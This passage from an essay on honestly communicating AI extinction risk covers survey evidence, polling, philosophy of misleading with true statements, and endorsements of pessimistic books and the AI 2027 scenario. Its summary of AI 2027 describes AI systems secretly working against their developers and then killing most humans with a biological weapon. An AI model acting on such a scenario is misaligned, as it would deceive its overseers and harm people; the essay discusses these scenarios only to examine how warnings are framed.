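For AI, some of the most direct evidence comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which reports how Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed people before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. The event was about a book Soares co-wrote, whose title predicts that everyone will die. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

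About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose one of seven bands for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Taking the middle of each band, the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people, 61 percent, didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 went up and 6 went down. How far they moved depended on how much they already knew about the subject:

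| Familiarity with the arguments, by their own account | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started with similar estimates, so newcomers weren't catching up with everyone else. Newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 across the whole audience. The fall among experts means little because it comes from two people.

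The study has no control group. The survey was anonymous, but some people might still have raised their answers because they had just heard the speaker argue for a high number and could guess what he hoped to see. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on this subject, and half of them didn't complete both surveys. The speaker also co-wrote the results. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems and describe the event as a single case whose results may not apply to other speakers or audiences.

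Soares thinks that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Listeners who moved from 50 to 70 percent had therefore moved towards his opinion, and the talk hadn't misled them about it. The same change after a talk by Ruth might mean that she had misled them about hers. The study shows that hearing about extinction for an hour can raise people's estimates, particularly if they are new to the subject, but it can't show whether they were responding to the arguments or to the emphasis.

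Readers also can't compare the survey's percentages directly with Ruth's 10 percent, because respondents had to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, and their answers covered severe disempowerment as well as death. Suppose Ruth had been in the audience and took the assumption to mean that somebody builds superintelligence. On her earlier estimates, she would then see a 20 percent chance that everyone dies and a further 40 percent chance that people survive under AI control with nearly all their potential gone. Those add up to 60 percent, so she would have ticked the 60 to 80 percent band, which also contained the audience's median answer after the talk, while still putting the overall chance of extinction at 10 percent.

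A test of Ruth's leaflet would need to vary only the emphasis. Researchers could print two versions that both give her estimate as 10 percent, one with extinction in the headline and the other with it in the sixth paragraph. They would then ask readers how likely the author thinks extinction is and how likely they themselves think it is. A second pair without the number would show how much the headline alone affects their answers. Neither Kestin and Soares nor Howe and her colleagues tried this. Hoes and Gilardi came somewhat closer with their AI headlines, but they varied the subject people read about rather than its prominence within the same message.

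### What the public already thinks

The effect of a leaflet also depends on what its readers already believed, and polls about AI can easily give the wrong idea of those beliefs. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That figure measures how many people are worried, but not how likely they think the threat is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent can be very concerned, as Ruth would be, and so can someone who puts it at 60 percent. A person could also think extinction more likely than not and tell the pollster that he isn't concerned, because he expects to die before it happens.

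The question also contains the word "could". To say yes, respondents needed only to think the threat possible and to mind about it.

Polls on priorities have the same limitation. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters polled by YouGov agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 percent did. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the voters thought extinction more likely than the students did, or were just readier to call something a global priority.

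At the Harvard event, Kestin and Soares asked the same people whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and how likely they thought catastrophe was. Before the talk, 93 percent agreed that it should be a priority, but only 57 percent put the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent or more. At least 36 percent of the audience must therefore have agreed while putting the chance below 40 percent. These people accepted Ruth's argument that an outcome can deserve great attention even if it isn't the one we should expect.

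Pollsters have to ask people for a probability to learn which one they have in mind. Rethink Priorities, a research group, did this in 2023. The median answer for extinction from AI was 15 percent, and the mean was 26 percent. The median was three times the figure AI researchers gave that year in answer to the main question of their survey, although that question also included disempowerment.

These answers call for caution because the battery experiment showed that people may give a probability far above the frequency they have in mind, and many respondents had probably never thought about the number before somebody asked for it. A person can say "15 percent" to a pollster and live as if the answer were zero. That would fit with AI's low rank among the public's worries in Trippenbach and colleagues' polls.

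Even so, the figures weaken Ruth's possible defence that most people treat the risk as zero. If the median person says 15 percent, more than half the public already thinks the risk is higher than she does. A leaflet that raised those readers' estimates would move them further from what Ruth believes.

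## When does true but selective emphasis count as deception?

Suppose Ruth's leaflet convinces a reader that she expects AI to kill everyone. His belief is false, though the leaflet contains no false sentences. Whether Ruth has deceived him depends partly on what deception is, which philosophers disagree about.

### Lying and misleading

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of a lie is a statement that the speaker doesn't believe but wants someone else to believe. Ruth believes AI could kill us all, so her headline isn't a lie, whatever her motives.

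She might still be trying to deceive people. In one of the entry's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Mary hasn't lied, but she wants John to conclude falsely that she hasn't seen Valentino. A true remark used this way is called a palter.

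Mary misled deliberately, but people also mislead each other by accident. Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul assumes she means C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers would say Steffi has deceived him. Many others think deception has to be intentional, and would say only that she misled him. On their view, if Ruth never wanted anyone to think she expects extinction, she hasn't deceived her readers, even if many of them think she does expect it, though she may still be to blame for misleading them.

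### Whether misleading is any better than lying

A dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor knows the son was killed this morning, but says, "I saw him yesterday and he was fine." Many people think this is better than saying "He's fine", which would be a lie.

The philosopher Jennifer Saul disagrees. In *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said*, she accepts that lying and misleading are different, but she doesn't think misleading is generally any better. In *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), she concludes that someone who feels a need to deceive might as well lie, except in a few special contexts. Barber (2019) sets out her reasoning in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*. If the distinction matters morally, there must be a relevant difference in the outcome, the motive or the method. The doctor's motive and the outcome are the same whichever sentence she chooses, so only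 the method differs. Saul thinks this matters no more than whether a murderer uses a gun or a knife. If she is right, a campaigner who wants readers to believe that extinction is likely gets no moral credit for carefully writing "could".

A traditional reply is that listeners are responsible for their own inferences. On the philosopher Jonathan Adler's reading of Kant, a liar is fully responsible for the false belief, but a misleader shares responsibility with the person who jumped to a conclusion. Saul answers that someone who mugs a careless victim, wandering through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet on show, is just as guilty as someone who mugs a victim who keeps to safe streets. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found the comparison unsettling, because a victim doesn't have to do anything to be mugged, while a listener has to form the false belief himself.

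Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, agrees with Saul on this point, because people in a conversation have to assume that the other is cooperating, so John can hardly be blamed for understanding Mary as he did. That seems right about Mary, whose answer has only one sensible interpretation. It is less clear about Ruth, whose headline could mean either that extinction is likely or that it matters even if it's unlikely. Her reader picked one of two reasonable interpretations, so he probably bears a little more responsibility than John.

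Webber nevertheless thinks lying is worse because it does more damage to trust. Once people catch someone lying, they can't rely on anything she says, but if they catch her misleading them, they can still ask a direct question and believe the answer. He gives the example of a television interview in which Jeremy Paxman put the same question to Michael Howard, a former British Home Secretary, twelve times in two minutes. Howard was obviously avoiding it, but viewers could also see that he wouldn't tell a direct lie. Ruth can claim some of the same credit if she gives her number to anyone who asks, but people reading a leaflet can't ask her.

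Philosophers disagree about whether misleading is better than lying. Berstler, in *What's the Good of Language?*, argues that a liar acts unfairly by breaking a convention of truthfulness that gives our words their meaning, while someone who misleads follows it. *Better lie* argues that misleading is usually worse because it exploits more trust. The listener has to work out what the speaker means as well as accept what she says. Barber thinks this dispute focuses on the wrong distinction, and that what matters is what a speaker expresses, whether she states it or insinuates it. For example, a professor whose reference for a philosophy student says only that she has excellent English and attends regularly has expressed a low opinion of her philosophy. On Barber's approach, Ruth's case depends on whether her headline expresses the view that extinction is likely, or whether some readers merely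 guess that she holds it.

### How people judge a true statement that misled them

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) examines how people react when they discover that someone has paltered, or misled them with true statements. In one experiment, 80 students each played a landowner negotiating face to face with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial development than for housing, and the buyer planned to develop it commercially. When the student asked about the buyer's plans, some buyers told the truth, some lied, and the rest paltered, for example by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

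The students wrote down the lowest price they would accept, learned the buyer's real plans, and then rated the buyer's honesty from 1 to 7:

| What the buyer did | Lowest price students would accept (average) | Honesty rating once they knew (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Paltered | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lied | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

Paltering worked about as well as lying, and the students judged it about as harshly. The small differences between the bottom two rows were not statistically significant.

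In an online version of the study with 98 pairs, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7 on average, while the sellers they dealt with rated it at 2.8. People seem to judge their own palters by whether the words were true, but other people's by whether the palter misled them. So Ruth should be wary of her own feeling that the leaflet is perfectly honest.

A direct question also makes a difference. In another experiment, 255 people imagined selling a car with engine trouble and making a true but misleading remark to a buyer about how smoothly it drove. They rated their own conduct worse if the buyer had asked about the engine (2.7 out of 7) than if he had only mentioned it in passing (3.4). Nobody asked for Ruth's leaflet, but if a woman stops at her stall and asks, "Do you honestly think this is going to happen?", and Ruth replies, "It could kill every one of us", that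 is much closer to a palter.

Harvard later concluded that one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other work, which she denies. Three of her four co-authors told Many Co-Authors, a project that checks where the data in her papers came from, that she had helped collect data for only one part of this paper, and the fourth didn't know (*Living #49*). That part was a survey in which 52 percent of 184 executives admitted paltering in at least some of their negotiations. The experiments described above don't depend on the survey.

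A bigger problem is that all of this is about bargaining. The students had lost money, at least within the game, to someone whose interests opposed theirs. A reader who discovers that Ruth's estimate is 10 percent has lost nothing comparable and may be relieved.

### Schneider's double ethical bind

The climatologist Stephen Schneider gave the best-known account of the pressure on people who warn the public. In the summer of 1988, drought and heat put the greenhouse effect on the covers of American magazines. Schneider (1988) welcomed the attention in *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, but worried that a cold, wet summer the next year would damage scientists' credibility. A twenty-second item on national television might reach 50 million people, but it left no time for caveats.

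He put the problem more memorably in *Discover* magazine in 1989. Scientists, he said, are bound to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But they are also human beings who want to make the world better, which here meant reducing the risk of disastrous climate change. To do that they needed broad support, so they had to capture the public's imagination and get "loads of media coverage". He said they therefore had to "offer up scary scenarios", make simplified, dramatic statements, and "make little mention of ...". No formula could solve this "double ethical bind", in his view. Each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", and he added, "I hope that means being both."

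Critics often leave out the last sentence of Schneider's statement. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further in the American Physical Society's newspaper, quoting Schneider as saying that scientists should consider "stretching the truth". Schneider had never said this, and Simon told the editor about the mistake after the issue had gone to print. Schneider replied that even Simon's corrected version misrepresented him. He had been objecting to the way sound bites force this choice on scientists, not recommending exaggeration. John Q (2005), in *Google and the quote doctors*, traced one shortened version through several publications and noted that Schneider's accusers had cut his caveats to make a more dramatic point, which is what they accused him of doing. A quotation trimmed like this is a palter, because every word is Schneider's but the reader gets a false idea of what he thought.

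The last sentence doesn't fully defend him, though, because if scientists have to find a "balance" between effectiveness and honesty, they may sometimes have to give up some honesty. A forensic scientist commenting on John Q's post thought that hoping to be honest wasn't good enough. He said that in court he brings up the limitations of his results himself instead of waiting for the cross-examination.

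Schneider's practical advice is better than his famous quotation. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, backed by longer articles and books. His own metaphor was a set of climate dice on which greenhouse gases replace some of the cold faces with hot ones. Hot summers become more common, but no single hot summer proves that the dice are loaded. Ruth could similarly compare AI to a revolver with ten chambers and one bullet. This is as alarming as her headline and takes only a few seconds to say, but nobody would think she expects extinction.

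### Four tests

Everyone who says anything chooses what to leave out. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, a post on LessWrong, points out that people always choose their words partly for reasons other than informing the listener, so avoiding outright lies doesn't guarantee much. But if selection were enough for deception, everyone would be deceiving everyone all the time. We need some way to tell which selections are deceptive, and there are four plausible tests:

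- Intention: does the speaker want the audience to form a false belief?
- Foresight: can she predict that they will?
- Openness: would she be content for them to learn her credence and her reason for stressing this outcome?
- Reaction: would they feel misled if they learned these things?

The tests often give the same result. Mary, for example, fails all of them. But suppose Ruth wants readers to understand that she means 10 percent, and knows from talking to people at her stall that a third of them think she expects the end of the world. She passes the intention test but fails the foresight test. Philosophers who think deception must be intentional would say she isn't a deceiver, but we might still blame her, as we blame drivers for accidents they could have foreseen.

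A campaigner's openness about her estimate can also fail to match how readers react to it. Ruth might gladly tell anyone her number, while some readers feel tricked because they had to ask. Another campaigner might hide her estimate of 10 percent because she thinks it sounds too low, when her readers would have thought it bad enough. This is plausible, since the median answer in Rethink Priorities' poll was higher than 10 percent.

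The reason for the emphasis matters as much as the number. If Ruth's leaflet would stop working once readers learned why she wrote it that way, it relies on their ignorance. She could add "I put extinction first because it would be so much worse than anything else", and the leaflet would work as well as before. Adding "I left out my estimate because you'd be less likely to sign" would undermine it.

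This makes openness the most useful test for a speaker examining her own conduct. She may easily convince herself that she never meant to mislead anyone, but she will find it harder to ignore not wanting her readers to see the email in which she decided to leave out the number. Even a speaker who passes this test can write a confusing leaflet, so she also needs to ask readers what they took it to mean.

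### Four messages from someone at 10 percent

Here is how the tests apply if Ruth, who puts extinction at 10 percent, is the speaker each time:

| Message | Does she intend a false belief? | Can she foresee one? | Would she be content for readers to know? | Would they feel misled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Center for AI Safety's sentence | No | In a few readers | Yes | Few would |
| "AI could kill us all" | Depends on her motive | In many readers | Depends on why she left out the number | Some would |
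| "AI will kill us all" | Yes, unless she means it as hyperbole | Yes | No | Most would |
| "I think this probably won't happen, and it is still the most important risk" | No | Perhaps, that she is less worried than she is | Yes | Hardly any would |

The Center's sentence lists preventing extinction as a priority alongside preventing nuclear war, and most people want governments to prevent a nuclear war even though they don't expect one. Some readers may still assume that the signers expect extinction, but Ruth can sign honestly.

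"AI could kill us all" is the difficult case, because the words alone don't show whether the writer is being deceptive. If Ruth wrote it to draw attention to a neglected danger and would happily add her estimate, she isn't deceiving anyone. If she wrote it hoping that people would read "could" as "probably will", she is trying to deceive them, and the truth of the sentence is at best a partial excuse. Two campaigners could therefore print the same leaflet and only one of them be dishonest. Both should expect some misunderstanding, given how high a probability people in the sea-level experiments took "possible" to mean.

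"AI will kill us all" looks like a plain lie, since Ruth thinks it's probably false. She might call it hyperbole, which Saul's definition of lying excludes, as when a man says that his children will be the death of him. But some people in this debate do expect AI to kill everyone and say so in nearly the same words, so a reader can't tell that Ruth is exaggerating. She might also say she means that AI will kill us *unless we act*, as when a doctor says that smoking will kill you. But she thinks that's probably false too, since she puts the chance of everyone dying at only 20 percent even if someone builds superintelligence on the current path.

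The last message is the safest, but it can mislead in the other direction, as "though it probably won't" misled Omar. Some readers will also stop at the first half. Someone who privately feared the danger but wanted to reassure the public could even use the message to mislead people with a true statement. "The most important risk" is also partly a value judgement, which readers may reject even if they accept her 10 percent.

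### Warnings, silence and predictable mistakes

Ruth's defenders say that people recognise a warning when they see one, as passengers do with an airline's safety card. But passengers already know that flying is very safe, while few readers know enough about AI to correct the impression a frightening headline gives.

Defenders also say that keeping quiet about extinction misleads people. If Ruth wrote only about fraud and lost jobs, readers would assume these were her worst fears. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count knowingly leaving someone with a false belief as deception by omission, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though others argue that keeping people ignorant isn't the same as deceiving them. A journalist commenting on John Q's post made a similar argument about scientists. When people know nothing about a subject, he wrote, they assume everything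 is fine, so making a fuss is "not just defensible but necessary" if it brings them closer to the truth.

This is a good reason for Ruth to mention extinction, perhaps first, but it doesn't justify leaving out how likely she thinks it is.

Critics reply that advocates who benefit from a predictable mistake are responsible for it. Suppose that after a month at her stall, Ruth notices that the people who ask, "So you think we've had it, then?" are the quickest to sign her petition. She didn't set out to mislead them. But if she orders another thousand copies unchanged, she has decided to keep collecting signatures that depend partly on a misunderstanding. Saul's point about muggings applies here, because the readers' carelessness doesn't entitle Ruth to take advantage of it.

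The critics have to show that advocates benefit. Leading with extinction may lose Ruth more signatures than it wins, going by Trippenbach and colleagues' test of messages. It also matters how easily she could prevent the misunderstanding. A leaflet has room for a clarifying line, and she has little excuse for leaving it out once she knows readers are misunderstanding her. It would be unreasonable to expect the same of someone holding a placard.

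### Alarm as a strategy

A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, might object that saving people's lives matters more than giving them accurate beliefs. If exaggerated fear led to slightly better laws and cut the chance of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point, it would save 82,000 people in expectation. That seems well worth misleading some readers about Ruth's opinion.

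But when students in the land experiment found out that a buyer had paltered, their trust in the buyer fell by 1.9 points on a seven-point scale, nearly as much as the 2.2 points for a buyer who had lied. Webber suggests that if the boy who cried wolf had only hinted at wolves, he could still have got help later by saying plainly that there was one. Rogers and colleagues' results suggest that the villagers might have distrusted him almost as much as if he had lied.

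Suppose that strategic alarm lowers the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point if nobody notices the strategy, but raises it by a hundredth of a point if somebody does, because ministers stop listening to the whole movement. It would then do more harm than good on average if the chance of exposure were above about one in eleven. These figures are invented, but exposure is quite likely for people who give their probabilities in interviews. If Ruth's estimate is right, there is also a 90 percent chance that AI never kills everyone, and people who thought she was predicting extinction may decide she was wrong long before the danger has passed.

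The risk of losing trust is a reason against only those strategies that might fail, but respect for the audience's judgement is also a reason against those that succeed. Schneider urged scientists to tell people that the odds are a scientific matter but that what to do about them is a choice about values. A man whose wife has dementia might accept a 10 percent risk from AI for the chance of a cure, but not a 60 percent risk. If Ruth lets him believe the risk is 60 percent, she has in effect made that choice for him. If she thinks he would choose badly because he would be gambling with everyone else's lives as well as his own, she should tell him so.

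The consequentialist could answer that his right to make up his own mind is worth less than 82,000 lives. But the head of an AI company who sincerely believed that his product would save millions of people could use the same reasoning to justify keeping quiet about extinction, and Ruth would object only to his calculation.

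## Can someone with moderate credence endorse a book or scenario in which everyone dies?

Campaigners also recommend other people's work, and some of the best-known work on AI and extinction comes from people far more pessimistic than Ruth. Suppose the only book she sells at her stall is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They mean the title literally. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review, quotes their line "We do not mean that as hyperbole." Although Yudkowsky and Soares aren't exaggerating their own view, Ruth may give a false idea of hers if customers assume that she agrees with the book.

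### What the title claims

The title shortens a conditional claim by Yudkowsky and Soares that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with techniques and understanding even remotely like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They don't confidently predict when that will happen. In the book's online supplement, they compare the title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend lifting a vial of poison. A miracle cure might save the friend, but nobody would stop to mention that possibility.

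The title is a conditional, so a person's overall probability of extinction doesn't show whether they agree with it. Ruth disagrees with it because she puts the chance of everyone dying at only 20 percent even if somebody builds superintelligence on the current path. The campaigner agrees with it because she is 95 percent sure that building superintelligence that way would kill everyone, although her overall probability of extinction is about the same as Ruth's.

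Critics sometimes drop the condition. Zach Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote that he was grateful to the authors for pushing AI safety into the mainstream, but that they were wrong that doom is inevitable. Others replied that the authors think humanity can survive by not building superintelligence, which is the point of the book. Robinson also cited estimates from 2022 that put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at around 0.4 to 3 percent. Those are overall probabilities, so someone could accept both them and the title. He added that most people wouldn't risk even a 0.3 percent chance of the people they love dying, which is close to Ruth's argument.

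Raemon (2025), in *The title is reasonable*, defended the book on LessWrong despite being less sure of its claim than its authors are. Raemon estimated that if anyone built superintelligence, there would be a 60 percent chance of everyone dying and an 80 percent chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. Raemon also suggested a milder title, "If anyone builds it, everyone loses". Ruth could just about accept that title, because she sees a 60 percent chance that, if anyone builds superintelligence, people either die or lose nearly all of humanity's potential.

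Neel Nanda commented that he disagreed with the title but thought the authors were acting reasonably given their beliefs. He took them to be claiming a probability above 98 percent, which he thought nobody could justify for something so complex and unfamiliar. He thought "more than 20 percent" was highly defensible and enough to support many of the same conclusions.

Ryan Greenblatt objected to the "if" part of the book's claim. He expects less capable AI systems to do an enormous amount of research before anyone builds superintelligence, so the methods and understanding used to build it won't be much like today's. He thinks the authors defend the narrow claim that building superintelligence directly with present methods would be fatal, but leave readers with the much broader claim that everyone will die on our current path unless there is a miracle or a long pause. Raemon answered that ordinary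 progress clearly wouldn't count as a big enough change by the book's standards, but accepted that people could reasonably disagree about how big the change would have to be. Someone who praises the book for its title should therefore know which of the two claims they are praising.

### What an endorser vouches for

People can recommend a book because its argument is worth hearing, because they share its sense of urgency, or because they think its conclusion is true. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research called the first two parts the best available explanation for a general audience of why advanced AI might turn against people. He said he would happily recommend the book, even though he wasn't persuaded of its thesis and thought the last part was poor. He expected some readers to believe the parts he thinks are wrong, but he preferred that to their never encountering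 a serious argument about the danger.

Collier notes in *More Was Possible* that the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz both recommend the book for general audiences, though they are much less certain than its authors about the main premise. Alexander's review makes his opinion clear, but a friend who passes on only that "Scott Alexander says you should read it" makes him sound more convinced than he is.

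Liron Shapira tried to collect endorsements in a more organised way. His *Statement of Support for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* invited LessWrong users to say that they supported the book. He defined support as thinking its thesis "likely, or at least all-too-plausibly right", hoping the book would become a bestseller and respecting its authors' institute. He modelled the statement on the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction.

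But that sentence is only about priority, while Shapira's first clause is about whether a prediction is true. An earlier version of Shapira's statement set the bar at 15 percent, which one commenter called absurd because the book "is plainly saying something much stronger than that". The same commenter put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45 percent and the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 30 percent, which makes the chance of both about 13.5 percent. That commenter was undecided about the statement. Another couldn't tell what probability "all-too-plausibly" meant. A third disliked the word "support" and thought "I agree with" the book would at least mean something.

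The third commenter was right about the word "plausible." Ruth could put the chance of everyone dying at 20 percent, find that scenario all too plausible, and sign in good faith alongside someone who puts the chance at 95 percent. A stranger counting the signatures would probably assume that all the signers thought the book was right. Refusing to sign doesn't reveal much about a person's view either. According to *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, some researchers who agreed with that statement still declined to sign it.

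The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog separated urgency from the conclusion more cleanly than most. He thinks the book's thesis is badly wrong, and lists five things that could save us, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed:

| What could prevent disaster | Chance that it does | Chance of disaster remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
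| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better ways of making them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss frightens people into shutting them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI isn't capable of killing or disempowering everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

The final figure covers disempowerment as well as death, and he adds perhaps another 8 percent for the chance that people use AI to cause similar disasters. He calls himself a rosy optimist among those who have studied the subject. Even so, he compares the 2.6 percent risk to riding in a car driven by a ten-year-old who has never driven before, and says the world should be doing a lot more to prevent an AI catastrophe. Harms, who works at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, replied that the review "gets the most important part right". So a person can fully share a book's alarm as long as he also says that he rejects its central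 prediction.

### When the conclusion changes the remedy

It matters which part of the book someone endorses, because the parts don't all lead to the same policies. People who put the chance of extinction anywhere from 3 to 95 percent can agree that governments should take the risk seriously, but they may not agree on what governments should do. Yudkowsky and Soares want an internationally enforced halt, and would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier argues that this proposal can't be separated from their near-certainty, so the details matter even to people who welcome the publicity. In comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she added that Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current safety techniques will necessarily fail, when they could have argued only that the techniques might fail.

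The philosopher Will MacAskill has the same worry. In a response to Rob Bensinger's post *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he described the risk of AI takeover as high but not extremely high, "e.g. 1%-40%". He favours an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, in which many technical and political measures each help a bit. He fears that promoting the book's view could draw people away from those measures, or convince them that we are doomed and there is no point in trying. He had recently failed to persuade someone who could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety. That person took the danger seriously but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was a big factor.

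One conversation is weak evidence, and MacAskill says he is agnostic about whether the book does more good than harm overall. Raemon guesses the opposite, that political movements do better with both an extreme wing and a moderate one, because the moderates can say that they only want some serious coordination. If Raemon is right, Ruth may want the book to sell well even though she disagrees with it. She would also have to say that she disagrees, because the moderate wing can only help if people know it exists.

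Distancing yourself from a strong claim can also mislead. A reviewer who puts the risk at 10 percent but spends the whole review arguing that 98 percent is too high may leave readers thinking he puts it at zero. MacAskill's original short review criticised the book and mentioned that he thought the risk of AI takeover was "enormously important". Bensinger took him to be fairly relaxed, and thought the phrase might be a polite way of describing a 1 in 10,000 risk. MacAskill accepted that the complaint about his tone had some merit, since many readers wouldn't know his broader views.

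### A story with dates in it

A scenario raises a further problem because its details can be wrong even if its general warning is right. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company whose AI systems take over its research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Staff find signs that the AI is working against them, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company continues, AI systems come to run nearly everything, and in 2030 they kill almost all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, humans stay in control.

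Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, led the project. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the AXRP podcast (*50*, 2026) that they included a hopeful ending partly because a single ending might make them seem more confident than they were. That was a sensible precaution, although they had written the race ending first because they found it the most plausible. But readers who aren't told the odds of the two endings may assume they are equally likely.

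The date in the title caused more trouble. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists each man's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the date by which he thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AGI will exist. AGI is roughly AI that matches top human experts in every field.

| When he gave it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
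|---|---|---|
| January 2024, at the start of the first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When *AI 2027* came out, neither of its two main forecasters thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027. They have explained that 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year. A person can give 2027 a 15 percent chance, more than any other year, and still expect AGI to come later. Lifland told AXRP that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that moving everything back a year or two would have been a lot of work.

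One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum called the choice of the most likely year "a bit disingenuous" and thought a later date would have been wiser. Someone else defended it, arguing that it is prudent to warn people about a danger that might come sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't. Ruth defends her headline with the same argument, and it has the same weakness here. It justifies telling people about 2027, but not letting them think that the authors expected it. Kokotajlo had at one point argued for an undated title, "What Superintelligence Looks Like".

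A computational physicist also went through the forecasting model behind the story and found mistakes. Lifland and Kokotajlo paid the critic a $500 reward and agreed to fix most of the problems, but maintained that there was a serious possibility of AI surpassing every human programmer by 2027. Lifland moved his estimate to 2033 partly because of corrections to the model.

The authors had stressed their uncertainty several times in the text, but journalists seem to have remembered the title. When the forecast dates moved, *Inc* reported that an expert who "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027" was changing his timeline. He had given 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, not for human extinction, and even in the race ending people survive until 2030. In November 2025, seven months after publication, the authors added a note to the foreword explaining what 2027 had meant.

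Kokotajlo's credence in catastrophe is separate from his timeline. In 2024 he told the *New York Times* that he saw a 70 percent chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. He isn't a moderate, and a two-year delay in his dates need not lower that figure. Someone who thinks AGI in 2027 was always a good guess may also believe that people will almost certainly survive it. Endorsing *AI 2027* could mean agreeing with its dates or its ending, and many of its admirers probably agree with neither.

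### Why details persuade

A detailed story is always less probable than its outline, because every added detail also has to come true. Suppose Ruth thinks that a fifth of the futures in which AI kills everyone would reach that point by 2030. She thinks the AI uses a biological weapon in half of those, and that in a tenth of that half it does so after the United States and China have signed a treaty that AI systems on both sides secretly rigged. She should then give events going roughly as in the race ending a probability of 10 percent × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Lifland recalls giving one such detail, the particular goals that AI systems have in the story, a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%".

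People tend to feel that added detail makes a scenario more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second scenario includes the break in relations, so it can't be more likely than the break alone. Yet the average estimate was 0.14 percent for the break alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and the break together, more than three times as high.

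They published the results in 1983 and called this the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Of 142 students, 85 percent said she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Some of them may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist", which would be a reasonable reading when the two options are side by side. That can't explain the forecasters' answers, because each forecaster saw only one version.

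The invasion makes a break in relations easier to believe because it gives a reason for the break. *AI 2027* does the same for human extinction. Many people who doubt that AI could kill everyone can't picture how it would happen, and the story gives them specific events, including stolen software, a vote and a treaty. It is also well told. Lifland says Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and credits him with much of the scenario's success.

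Some of this persuasion is justified. Someone who had assumed there was no route to catastrophe may reasonably raise her estimate after learning of one. Leaving out every surprise would also mislead readers, as Lifland points out. If some wild event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month. But the chance of at least one such event in three years is about 67 percent, so a story that always picked the most likely next step would be too calm. Still, readers can't easily tell how much the story changed their estimate by teaching them something and how much by giving them something they can picture.

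### What to write on the card

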